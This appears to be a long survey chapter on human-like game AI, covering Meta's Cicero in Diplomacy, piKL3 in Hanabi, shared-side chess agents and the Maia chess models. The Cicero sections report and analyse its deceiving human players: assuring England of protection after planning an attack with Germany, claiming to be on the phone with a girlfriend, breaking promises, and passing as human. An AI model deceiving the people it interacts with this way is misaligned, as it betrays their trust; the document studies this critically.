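The language model therefore learned to write messages that convey whatever plan it receives, and it would presumably write just as fluently about a false one. Cicero's messages were mostly honest because the planner gave the model the move Cicero currently planned to make.

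To save time, Cicero took its plans for later turns from a model of what people would do next rather than from the planner. An offer to help next year was therefore something a person might write in that position, but Cicero had not worked out a plan for giving that help.

### Filtering the messages

The language model still made many mistakes, such as describing impossible moves or contradicting earlier messages. Sixteen classifiers filtered its messages for nonsense and rejected 53% of those it generated during the league games.

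Another filter checked whether a message fitted Cicero's plan. It compared the probability that the imitation model gave to Cicero's planned move with and without the message in the conversation, and rejected the message if it made the move noticeably less likely. This could stop Cicero from, for example, promising to stay out of Burgundy while planning to enter it. In tests the filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan, but there were only 20 such messages.

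The third main filter was meant to stop Cicero from revealing too much, since a player who knows where an attack will come can more easily stop it. In sensitive situations, Cicero wrote eight messages, predicted how each would change the recipient's moves and calculated the resulting expected value of its own planned move. It discarded the three messages with the lowest values and picked one of the others at random. When experts compared pairs of messages, they preferred the accepted one 62% of the time.

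Cicero was designed to avoid lying about its current plan, but it could keep that plan secret. The plan filter removed false assurances, and the value filter removed true statements that would help an opponent.

### A shared anchor for self-play

Cicero's value function was trained through self-play, but simulating full conversations in millions of training games would have taken too much computation. Bakhtin and colleagues relied instead on how conversation affects people's moves. When two players have agreed on an attack, their orders show the coordination, even if the record doesn't include their messages.

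They developed *Correlated and Shared piKL* (CoShar piKL), which replaces the seven separate anchors with one anchor for the combined moves of all players. If a is a combination of everyone's moves and aᵢ is player i's part of it, the policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ)/λ),

with the sum running over all seven players. The method favours combinations that people often play and that are good for the players involved. If the players in the anchor move independently, it gives the same result as ordinary piKL.

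Suppose human players of France and Germany attack Ruhr and Munich equally often and choose the same target 90% of the time. Munich is worth 0.03 more than Ruhr to each of them, and λ is 0.03. With a shared anchor, both choose Munich 82% of the time and both choose Ruhr 11% of the time, so they match 93% of the time. With separate anchors, each would independently choose Munich 73% of the time, and they would match 61% of the time.

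The full method required too much computation for Diplomacy, where 35 candidates for each of seven players give about 64 billion combinations. The researchers therefore approximated a single planning step on each turn, with λ = 0.03, and trained the joint policy slightly towards the result, keeping the anchor fixed throughout.

Tests suggest that the shared anchor worked as intended. Against six agents that coordinated their moves, a planner using the resulting value function scored 55%, compared with 47% for one trained as Diplodocus was. In a pool of agents that moved independently, the first planner scored 22% and the second 26%. A position's value depends partly on coordination, so the value function has to match how the other players will behave.

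### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in a webDiplomacy league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Negotiation turns lasted five minutes, and each game ended after eight game years. Its 82 opponents included beginners and strong players.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%. The scores of the seven players in each game add up to 100%, so its six opponents averaged 12.4%. An equal share would be 14.3%, and Cicero scored about 1.8 times that.

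Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It was fourth of 46 in the supplement's table of scores. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, behind a person whose score averaged 35.0% over 11 games. It also won an eight-game, 21-participant tournament within the league.

The paper gives no standard error for the 25.8%. In the team's simulated games, the standard error was 1.7 points over 280 games, which would correspond to about 4.5 points over 40 games. Cicero was almost certainly better than the average league player, but the results can't show whether it was better or worse than the first-place player.

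Cicero's opponents did not know that they were playing an AI. The website told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but the researchers identified Cicero to everyone only after the league ended, when they also asked players for permission to publish their conversations. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they expected disclosure to distort the games. In their earlier no-press experiments, several players had tried to find the agent so they could attack it.

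No message during the games suggested that anyone thought Cicero was an AI, though one player voiced a suspicion about one of its accounts in a chat after a game. This is a fairly weak test of humanlike conversation, because the players had little time and no particular reason to look for a machine. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that Cicero passed as human partly because of the time pressure and partly because people make similar mistakes.

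*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. The researchers told the players that AIs were present and asked them to guess which opponents were AIs. The F-score of these guesses, which combines the share of AIs that players identified with the share of accusations that were correct, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end.

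Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero once they know to look. The final score is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because about two-thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero, so someone who accused every opponent would also score about 0.8 under the usual definition. Players who had met Cicero before did better than newcomers, which is stronger evidence.

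### Tactics or persuasion

Good negotiation and good moves probably both helped Cicero win, but most of the evidence suggests that the moves mattered more.

Brown and colleagues tested versions of Cicero in simulated games, each with one version playing against six copies of another agent. The imitation agents in this table chose both their moves and their message plans by copying people.

| Version of Cicero | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
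|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Messages without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Ignores messages and sends none | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Value function trained only on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |

Conversation seems to matter enormously in games against imitation agents, almost regardless of the messages' content. In human games, friendly players write to each other a lot, and the imitation agents had learned to respond to the number of messages. Brown and colleagues warn that games against these agents are a poor test of dialogue.

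In games against six copies of Cicero, a version that took no part in conversation lost about 4 points, and one with a weaker value function lost about 6. Sending more messages made no clear difference.

Wongkamjan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 180 games played only by copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages, which were either normal, reduced to their content about moves, or taken at random from old games. The best kind of message added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), whereas playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. These results show little benefit from meaningful messages between copies of Cicero, but people may respond to conversation differently.

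Cicero won 20 of the 24 games with people. Because it held 59% of the seats, it would have won about 14 if everyone had played equally well. Its advantage was largest as Austria, where it finished with an average of 7.9 centres, compared with 1.0 for people.

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded each player's planned orders before the conversation. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that had not been in the original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people but only 8.6% of their attempts to persuade Cicero. Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people.

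The players in this study knew that they were facing AIs, which may have made Cicero less persuasive. In the league, where nobody knew, Cicero's conversations did improve its coordination. The researchers counted how often a player's unit supported another player's move, or received such support, and the move took place. Cicero's orders at the end of negotiation produced 2.6 such moves per game, compared with 2.1 for the orders it would have given before any messages. Its human opponents coordinated better, with 3.5 per game, but Cicero still outscored most of them.

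DipLLM, a later language-model agent, plays only no-press Diplomacy, in which players can't exchange messages. Its results therefore can't show whether a better language model would have made Cicero a better negotiator.

### How a sincere promise becomes a broken one

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *We need to talk about Cicero* notes that Mike Lewis, a member of the team, went further on Twitter, where he wrote that Cicero would never intentionally backstab but that "sometimes it changes its mind".

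Cicero can change its plan at any point before the deadline. Suppose it is playing France and can either leave England alone, for an expected score of 0.200, or attack, for 0.195. After a friendly conversation, the anchor assigns a probability of 70% to peace and 10% to attacking. Cicero chooses peace and truthfully tells England so.

Germany then offers support, which raises the attack's expected score to 0.215. The friendly conversation favors keeping the promise only through the penalty, which is worth 0.003 × ln 7, or about 0.006, if the anchor's probabilities stay the same. The attack is now better by 0.015, so Cicero switches to it. This breaks its promise to England, although the message was true when Cicero sent it.

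This calculation gives a promise no weight of its own. Cicero modeled how messages would affect the current turn, but not how its conduct might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. A person in the same position might hesitate because England will remember the betrayal. Cicero's value function could reflect the risk of having an enemy on the board, but it did not take the conversation as input, so it could not account for the promise.

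Cicero also had no rule requiring it to tell England about the change. The value filter would tend to remove such a warning, because England could use it to prepare a defence.

### Evidence of deception

Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined the published game records and reached a much harsher conclusion in *AI Deception* (2023; published in *Patterns* in 2024), calling Cicero an "expert liar". They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth, so their argument doesn't require Cicero to have beliefs or intentions.

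The main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It first agreed with Germany on a plan to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another exchange, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.

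Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero offered to protect England only after making the plan with Germany. *We need to talk about Cicero* considers whether Cicero might have changed its plan several times, so that every message was true when it was sent. It concludes that this is technically possible but an absurd way to think about honesty, since England is deceived either way.

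The design allows for other explanations too. The plan filter missed about a third of the contradictory messages in its small test, so a false assurance could have got through. An intent also could not express a conditional promise to help if someone invaded. And to answer quickly, Cicero used a separate computer for each conversation, which Brown and colleagues say could leave its messages slightly out of date about its talks with other players. Knowing which explanation is right would require seeing the plans behind each message.

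None of these explanations would have helped England, but they matter for deciding what to fix. Better filters would prevent accidental contradictions, but not promises that later became advantageous for Cicero to break.

Park and colleagues also cite a message that Cicero sent after a ten-minute technical failure. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. They suggest that this reply may have increased the player's trust. The claim was false, but it probably didn't come from the planner, which chose only orders. The language model was trained on messages from people who talked about their private lives, and Cicero's developers had already blocked about 100 words and phrases to stop it from inventing such details.

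Meta has not offered a detailed defence. In a statement to the news agency AFP, carried in Inquirer's *AI is already deceiving us, experts warn*, the company did not dispute the deceptions and said that Cicero was "purely a research project" trained only to play Diplomacy. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies kinds of deception by language models, still cites Cicero's promises to allies as a case of fabricated commitments.

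### How often Cicero broke its word

To measure how common deception was, Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program to extract promised moves from messages and compare them with the orders that players submitted. The program flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people as broken commitments, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other.

In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the program's flags were correct, and it found 71% of the cases that experts identified. It wrongly flagged about 0.4% of honest messages, which could account for half of Cicero's total. If the error rate was similar for people's messages, the real gap between Cicero and people was wider than in the raw figures. But the program checked only specific moves, so it would miss a false offer of alliance. It also couldn't tell a lie from a change of plan.

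On this evidence, it is reasonable to call Cicero "largely honest" by the standards of Diplomacy players, but not to claim that it would never backstab. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, told Vice that Cicero played better when it didn't lie (*Meta's board gaming AI learned not to lie*). That may be true against people, who can punish a liar. The simulated games don't confirm it, because removing the link between messages and plans did not lower Cicero's score.

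In Wongkamjan and colleagues' study, people who played against Cicero marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people, although they were very poor at recognizing real lies. By their own account, they also lied more often to Cicero (about 5% of messages) than to each other (2%). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that this was because players expected Cicero not to hold a grudge.

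## Playing with human partners in Hanabi and shared chess

In the card game Hanabi, the whole team shares one score, so nobody gains from lying, whereas Diplomacy players may lie because their interests conflict. Hanabi partners can still misunderstand each other.

### Why conventions decide a game of Hanabi

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and can see their partner's cards but not their own. The team has to play each colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point for every correct card, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint identifying all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. A hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and a discard restores one. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

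A hint conveys little by itself, so players rely on conventions. If Ann tells Ben that one of his cards is red, she may mean that he should play it now or keep it. If Ben guesses wrong, he may waste the only red 5 in the deck. Programs that play only with copies of themselves don't need human conventions and average up to 24.61 points. But *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes play with unfamiliar partners as unsolved.

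### Search that stays close to human play

Jacob and colleagues also tested piKL in Hanabi. They trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. Since players can't see their own cards, a second network estimates which hands are plausible. For each legal move, the program samples some of these hands, plays out the rest of the game with the imitation policy in both seats, and averages the final scores. These averages are the Q values in the piKL formula, so λ is measured in Hanabi points.

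The table shows how often each version's top choice matched the human move in 4,000 games kept out of training, and its average score when both players used it.

| Version | Human moves matched | Score, drawing moves at random | Score, always playing the top move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy, no search | 63.6% | 8.8 | 19.7 |
| Search, λ = 10 | Slightly above 63.6% | 15.2 | 22.0 |
| Search, λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 | 22.9 |
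| Search, λ = 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 | 23.4 |
| Search, λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| Search, λ = 0 | 25.3% | 20.2 | 20.0 |

At λ = 10, search raised the score a lot and predicted human moves at least as well as imitation did, though the small gain in accuracy could be due to chance. Part of the improvement in score comes from avoiding games in which the team loses all its points. The imitation policy scores only 8.8 when it picks its moves at random, because the team can lose everything after three bad picks.

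The penalty also helps two searching players work together. Each searching player assumes that its partner follows the imitation policy, which is false when both search. Without a penalty, two searching players that always play their top move score 20.0, while one searching player with an imitation partner scores 22.8. At λ = 0.5, two searching players do better than one, scoring 23.7 compared with 23.1. The penalty seems to keep both players close enough to the imitation policy for their assumption to be roughly right.

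### The three steps of piKL3

Hu and colleagues used this kind of search to build piKL3, an agent meant to play with real people. It takes three steps.

The first step produces a better model of human players. The researchers generated 250,000 games between searching players, each with λ drawn from around 1, 2, 5 or 10 and all anchored to the original imitation policy. They then trained a new network to imitate these games, with the approximate λ as an input so that it can represent players of different skill. Playing with copies of itself, the new network scores 21.8 at λ = 10 and 22.7 at λ = 1, compared with 19.7 for the original imitation policy. Generating the games took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors.

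In the second step, a new agent learns by reinforcement learning to play well with this human model. It chooses moves with the greedy version of piKL, still anchored to the original imitation policy, at λ = 0.1. The agent therefore chooses a move that people play 100 times less often than another only if its expected score is almost half a point higher. This penalty on rarer moves affects only which moves the agent chooses, so the values it learns are still estimates of the score.

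The third step adds search during real games, because people sometimes create situations that never came up in training. This search is anchored to the agent from the second step instead of the imitation policy, with λ set to 2. If that agent favours one move over another by 100 to 1, the search selects the less favoured move only if it would gain more than 9.2 points. Differences that large mostly occur when a mistake would lose the team's last life.

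### Games with strangers and with experts

Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with an ordinary best response to the imitation policy. This baseline used the same idea as BRBot in Diplomacy and had no penalty or search.

In the first experiment, 56 volunteers of all skill levels each played with a human expert, the baseline and piKL3, in random order and without knowing which was which. The experts had all played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Partners could not agree on conventions or practise together beforehand.

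| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the baseline | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 2 newcomers | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The human experts did surprisingly badly with strangers who weren't experts. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts share a few well-known sets of conventions and mostly play with people they know. The two AI agents had learned from a much broader range of players.

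The paper concludes that piKL3 outperformed the experts, but the 2.6-point lead is only about 1.4 standard errors if one treats the two sets of games as independent. A comparison within each volunteer might be more precise. The experiment also doesn't clearly distinguish piKL3 from the baseline, since most of the 0.45-point gap between them comes from a single game in which piKL3 and a newcomer scored 20.

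The second experiment compared the two agents. Experts played up to 20 games each, switching agents after every game, and earned $0.60 per point. They knew which agent they were playing with. They averaged 22.2 points over 113 games with piKL3, reaching a perfect 25 in 32% of them, and 21.2 points over 111 games with the baseline, reaching 25 in 23%.

Hu and colleagues report p-values of 0.097 for the scores and 0.058 for the perfect games. These values match one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11. piKL3 is probably the better partner for experts, but the ordinary best response was already a good partner. The researchers couldn't run enough games to test the three steps separately, so it isn't clear which helped.

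### When human data is scarce

piKL3 depends on a large collection of human games. Dizdarević and colleagues tested what happens with much less. Their agents could learn from only 1,858 two-player games, and then played 1,000 games with stand-ins for people. The stand-ins came from a private collection of more than 100,000 games, through imitation followed by self-play with a KL penalty. This training raised their scores with copies of themselves by 3 to 4 points over imitation, but lowered their accuracy on human moves by 3 to 8 percentage points, so here strength had a cost.

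The best agent in the test used no human data. It was trained with off-belief learning, in which each agent in a series interprets its partner's past moves as if the previous agent had made them. This stops the agents from inventing arbitrary codes. The off-belief agent averaged 21.0 points, compared with 19.4 for an ordinary best response to imitation, 12.8 for self-play with a KL penalty and 2.1 for imitation alone. With the full collection, the best response to imitation reached 22.6. At least in Hanabi, then, an anchor is only useful if there is enough data to make it a decent model of people. However, the stand-ins were themselves trained with a KL penalty and may differ from real players.

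Driving seems to need far less data. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, anchored self-play to an imitation policy trained on 30 minutes of driving. In 10,000 new traffic scenes with replayed human drivers, the anchored car collided in 14.7% of runs and reached its goal in 76.3%. Without the anchor, those rates were 27.3% and 67.4%. In the training scenes, the anchored car also stayed much closer to the recorded drivers' paths, but reached about 1% fewer goals. The imitation policy reached its goal less than half the time, so even a policy that drives poorly can be a useful anchor. In a larger 2026 study, Cornelisse and colleagues found that unanchored cars finished their trips in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for anchored ones. Of the collisions that unanchored cars caused, 23% exceeded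 a severity threshold of 15 mph, compared with 2% for anchored cars. But in the 200 hardest scenes, anchored cars still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

### Sharing a chess side with a weak partner

A good partner doesn't have to play like a human. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024), a strong chess program shares one side of the board with Maia1100, a much weaker model that imitates players rated about 1100. Their opponents are Leela, at roughly 3,050 Elo, and another copy of Maia1100.

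The shared chess games used two formats. In *tag team*, a coin flip before each move decides which partner plays it, and the two can't consult. In *hand and brain*, a popular chess variant, the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak one chooses a move with a piece of that type.

The researchers built three kinds of strong partner:

- The *tree* agent adds Monte Carlo tree search to Maia, so it plans as if everyone played like Maia.
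- The *expector* considers who might make the next two moves and how they would play. It picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves its partner might make with each type of piece.
- The *attuned* agent is a version of Leela with further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

The scores below count a draw as half a win.

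| Strong partner | Tag team, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three agents lose heavily to Leela when playing alone but beat it when both have a weak partner. The supplement also lists 55.0% for the expector and 56.0% for the attuned agent in hand and brain, so their order there is uncertain. A second Maia is a far worse partner (last row), which rules out the explanation that Leela is too strong to work with Maia.

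Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move lowered a side's chance of winning. In tag team, the expector's moves lowered it by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the expector's weak partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's lost 4.21. This 0.84-point advantage is four times the 0.21 points the expector gave up on its own moves.

Some of that gain comes from leading the opposing Maia into mistakes. A version of the expector that only set traps for the weak opponent scored 62.5%. A version that only tried to help its own weak partner scored 57.0%, so helping also works, but less well.

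The agents also need a good model of their partner. The researchers replaced Maia1100 with models of 23 individual Lichess players, while the expector predicted their moves using the general Maia model closest in rating. The expector's median score fell to 53.3%, though it still won significantly more than half the points with 18 of the 23 models. It scored only 44% with a weakened Stockfish that was about as strong as Maia1100 but played in a very different style. No people took part in any of these games.

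### Humanlike moves and moves a partner can follow

Unlike a piKL planner, a skill-compatible agent is not penalized for strange moves as long as its partner can handle the resulting position.

In the opening-trap position, if White takes the pawn with the knight and Black captures the queen, White must find two precise moves to give checkmate. Suppose a strong and a weak player share White's side in tag team, and the strong player always finds these moves. If the weak player finds each move half the time, White finds each one 75% of the time and gives checkmate 56% of the time. If the weak player finds each move only a quarter of the time, White gives checkmate 39% of the time. In that case, if White loses whenever the checkmate fails, the pawn capture has an expected score of 0.39, compared with 0.50 for castling.

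The piKL penalty on the capture is the same in both cases because it depends only on how often people make that move. A piKL planner can account for the follow-up only through its value estimates, as the Hanabi programs do when they simulate a human partner.

The two goals still overlap. The tree agent uses a human policy to guide its search, and it was the best partner in hand and brain. But the attuned agents chose moves much like Leela's, and the expector had no penalty for unusual moves. These results show that an agent can also be a good partner without playing like a human.

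West, Anderson and colleagues have since applied the tag-team idea to language models in *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025). They trained a model on school maths problems while a weaker model randomly took over parts of its answers. Within 20 training updates, the stronger model's use of a notation unfamiliar to its partner fell from 99% to 0%. The stronger model remained more accurate than the weaker one.

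*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a KL penalty on competition maths problems. A frozen copy of the model from before training served as both the weaker partner and the reference for the KL penalty. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts.

| Training method | Alone | Alternating steps with the weaker model |
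|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 55.6% | 52.4% |
| With a weak KL penalty (0.001) | 55.2% | 52.1% |
| With a strong KL penalty (0.1) | 50.2% | 49.2% |
| With shared answers | 54.9% | 54.7% |

The weak penalty changed almost nothing, and the strong one made the model worse at both tasks. Training on shared answers kept nearly all of the model's ability when it worked with the weaker partner. The standard errors are about two points, though. Jiao and colleagues also tried only two penalty strengths, one a hundred times the other, so a value in between might have done better.

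## Training a model to play at a chosen rating

The shared chess games needed a weak partner that plays and makes mistakes like a person rated about 1100. Human-regularized search can't supply one because it strengthens an imitation policy. For decades, programmers created weaker opponents by making a strong engine play worse.

### Weak engines and weak players

Developers usually weakened a chess engine by limiting how far ahead it looked or by making it play a random move now and then. In tests by McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, neither Stockfish nor Leela matched more than about 46% of human moves, and limiting Stockfish's search changed its strength much more than its resemblance to people. Versions with depth limits of 11, 13 and 15 differ considerably in strength but matched human moves almost equally often. The depth-15 version matched 41.1% of the moves of 1900-rated players. The depth-1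 version matched 39.1%, more than the 35.4% matched by the stronger depth-5 version.

Leela learns from self-play, so earlier copies of its network provide another range of weaker opponents. These don't correspond to human skill levels either. One copy matched 40% of human players' moves, whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

Adding random errors to an engine makes its play less like a human's. If a typical position has 30 legal moves, a random move matches the human one about 3% of the time. An engine that normally matches 41% of human moves would therefore match only about 33% if it moved at random on every fifth turn.

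Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) describes depth-limited Stockfish as ordinary Stockfish with a lot of noise added. Human mistakes are more predictable than that. Even when people made terrible mistakes, such as giving away a queen, the Maia models predicted the exact move about 25% of the time, which would not be possible if the blunders were random. Many weak players evidently make the same mistakes in the same positions, so a network can learn them.

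### Nine networks for nine rating bands

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia using Leela's network design, but trained it to predict the next human move instead of the best one. They trained nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each was trained on 12 million Lichess games in which both players were rated in that band. Leela can go from random moves to superhuman play with that many games, so a lack of data does not explain the Maia networks' weaker play.

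Each network receives the current board and the previous 12 half-moves, and chooses a move without any search. Including the previous half-moves raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

| Network | Rating band it predicted best | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

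Unlike the engines, each Maia network predicts moves best for players in one part of the rating scale, and its accuracy falls for players rated higher or lower. It is usually most accurate one rating band above the players it learned from, which may be another effect of averaging over many people's blunders.

The networks often choose the same move despite their different ratings. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 agree in 65% of positions. Maia 1900 and the strongest Leela that the researchers tested agree in 63%.

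### One network for every rating

The Maia team trained the nine networks separately, so nothing ensured that their predictions were consistent from one rating level to the next. One network might predict the right move in a position, the next a terrible mistake, and the one after that the right move again. People rarely improve like that, so the models were a poor guide to what a player should learn next.

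Tang and colleagues replaced all nine networks with one, Maia-2, which takes both players' ratings as inputs. It sorts ratings into 11 bands and learns an *embedding*, a list of numbers, for each band. The first part of the network turns the board into a set of features, which *attention* layers then combine. Each feature has a query, which the network compares with the other features to calculate how much each should contribute. Maia-2 adds the two players' rating embeddings to these queries, so the same features can carry different weight for a beginner and an expert.

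A single network can also learn from games between players of very different strength, which the original Maia was not trained on. Tang and colleagues gave such games extra weight and trained Maia-2 on 169 million games in all. Maia-2 has 23 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 92 million for the nine Maia networks together.

When trained on the same pool of games as Maia, Maia-2 matched 52.7% of human moves with rating-dependent attention and 51.8% without it. In a randomized experiment on Lichess, people asked for a rematch 41.2% of the time against Maia-2 and 40.3% of the time against Maia.

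### What a higher rating does to one position

Maia Chess gives an example in which White can push a pawn to b6, attacking the queen, or capture on a6. The push is tempting but loses most of White's advantage. The Maia networks for ratings 1100 to 1400 predict the push, and those for 1500 to 1900 predict the capture.

With Maia-2, a user can keep the position fixed and change only the rating. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses this to study what the network still represents when it is set to play weakly. To see what happens to the move probabilities, suppose a model gives these figures for the opening-trap position:

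| Rating input | Castle | Pawn push | Knight capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1500 | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| 1900 | 25% | 15% | 60% |

The knight capture becomes more likely throughout, but the model's most likely move changes only once, somewhere between 1500 and 1900. Lowering λ in piKL would also shift probability towards the capture, because piKL favors moves with higher estimated values. In a rating-conditioned model, the shift happens because higher-rated players made such captures more often in the training games, and raising the rating doesn't make the model look further ahead.

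Real models are less consistent than this table. Tang and colleagues examined 100,000 positions and counted those in which the probability of the correct move rose with every increase in rating. This held in about 27% of positions for Maia-2 and about 1% for the original Maia networks, though even one tiny dip in probability was enough to exclude a position. As the rating rose, Maia-2's first choice switched once from a wrong move to the right one and stayed there in about 22% of positions, compared with about 17% for Maia.

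Maia-2's predicted moves also vary less with rating than the original Maia's. Changing the moving player's rating alters Maia-2's top move in at most 22% of positions, while two original Maia networks only 200 rating points apart predict different moves in 21% to 23%. The two studies used different positions, but the comparison suggests that much of the difference between neighbouring Maia networks came from training them separately and had little to do with how people improve.

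The opponent's rating matters much less. Changing it alters at most 6% of Maia-2's choices. This seems plausible because the best move doesn't depend on who the opponent is, although people sometimes take more risks against weaker players.

### Maia-3: squares, history and a blended rating

Maia-3 uses Chessformer, the network design that Monroe and colleagues introduced in 2026. Chessformer treats each of the 64 squares as a *token*, a separate item that exchanges information with the others through attention. Each token has 96 numbers, 12 for each of eight positions, that record which piece, if any, stood on its square in the current position and the seven before it. Another 256 numbers describe the two players' ratings.

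Attention on its own has no information about where the squares are, so Chessformer calculates an adjustment for every pair of squares, based on the whole position. If a rook is on c1, for example, the adjustment can give more weight to squares a rook's move away. In small versions of Maia-3, this raised accuracy to 55.4%, from 54.7% with a fixed label for each square. The network then scores moves by pairing the square a piece leaves with the square it reaches.

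Tang and colleagues had left earlier positions out of Maia-2, thinking these had little effect on human choices, but a small Maia-3 scored 55.4% with seven earlier positions and 54.0% with only the current board. Using 31 earlier positions brought no further gain. History helped most with weaker players, probably because recent moves reveal something about the player that the rating doesn't.

Maia-3 also drops Maia-2's rating bands. It learns one embedding for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and blends them. For a player rated k, the embedding is

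e(k) = γ × e(weak) + (1 − γ) × e(strong), where γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

A rating of 1500 gives a blend of 70% weak embedding and 30% strong embedding, and a rating of 2500 gives half of each. This formula distinguishes a 2100 player from a 2500 player, whereas Maia-2 puts everyone above 2000 in the same group. The network's response to the blend can be nonlinear, even though the blend changes linearly with rating.

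The formula accepts any number, but the model was trained only on human ratings. Maia Chess' *Human-AI Collaboration for Chess* gives the current network's range as 600 to 2600 on the Lichess scale. A setting of 4000 would require the model to extrapolate beyond the ratings of existing players. Most games come from the middle of the human rating range, so Monroe and colleagues resampled their training games to give 22 rating bands roughly equal weight.

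Users also have to choose a *temperature*, which controls how the model picks a move from its predicted probabilities. CSSLab's page for the released code, *Maia-3*, lists temperature as a separate setting from the player's rating and the opponent's rating. At temperature zero the model always plays its most likely move, which can change its strength. A model set to 1500 may therefore predict moves well but win more or less often than a 1500-rated player.

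### The models on one test set

Monroe and colleagues compared the models on the blitz positions that *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* used to test Allie. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1 points.

| Model | Parameters | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, medium version | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
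| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, small version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Maia, network closest to the player's rating | 92 million for all nine | 51.6% |

Maia-3 scores 5.1 points higher than Maia-2. About 2.0 of those points come from the new design and training data, since the small Maia-3 without history scores 54.0% even with fewer parameters than Maia-2. Adding history contributes another 1.4 points, and enlarging the network from 5 million to 79 million parameters contributes the remaining 1.7.

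Maia-2's lead over the original Maia is less certain. It is only 0.4 points here, whereas Tang and colleagues reported almost 2 when comparing Maia-2 with a single Maia network used for everyone. Their lead falls to 0.8 points when the best Maia network is used for each of their three skill groups. However, *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) reports a lead of 1.8 points on the 2020 test positions, even with the Maia network matched to the player's rating.

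Maia-3 improves most at predicting the moves of the strongest players, where its accuracy is up to 5 points higher than that of earlier models without search. For weak and intermediate players, accuracy seems to level off at around 50%. Monroe and colleagues argue that weaker players' moves are simple but inconsistent, so even a much better model can't predict many more of them. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves are harder to work out, so a larger network or search can help more.

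### Imitating a particular player

Two players with the same rating can have very different styles. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020, final version 2022), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues continued training Maia 1900 on the games of one person at a time. The table shows how accuracy on that person's other games varied with the number of games the person had played.

| Games played | Closest Maia network | Personal model |
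|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, the personal model was worse than the general one, probably because it overfit the small sample. It needed about 5,000 games to be useful.

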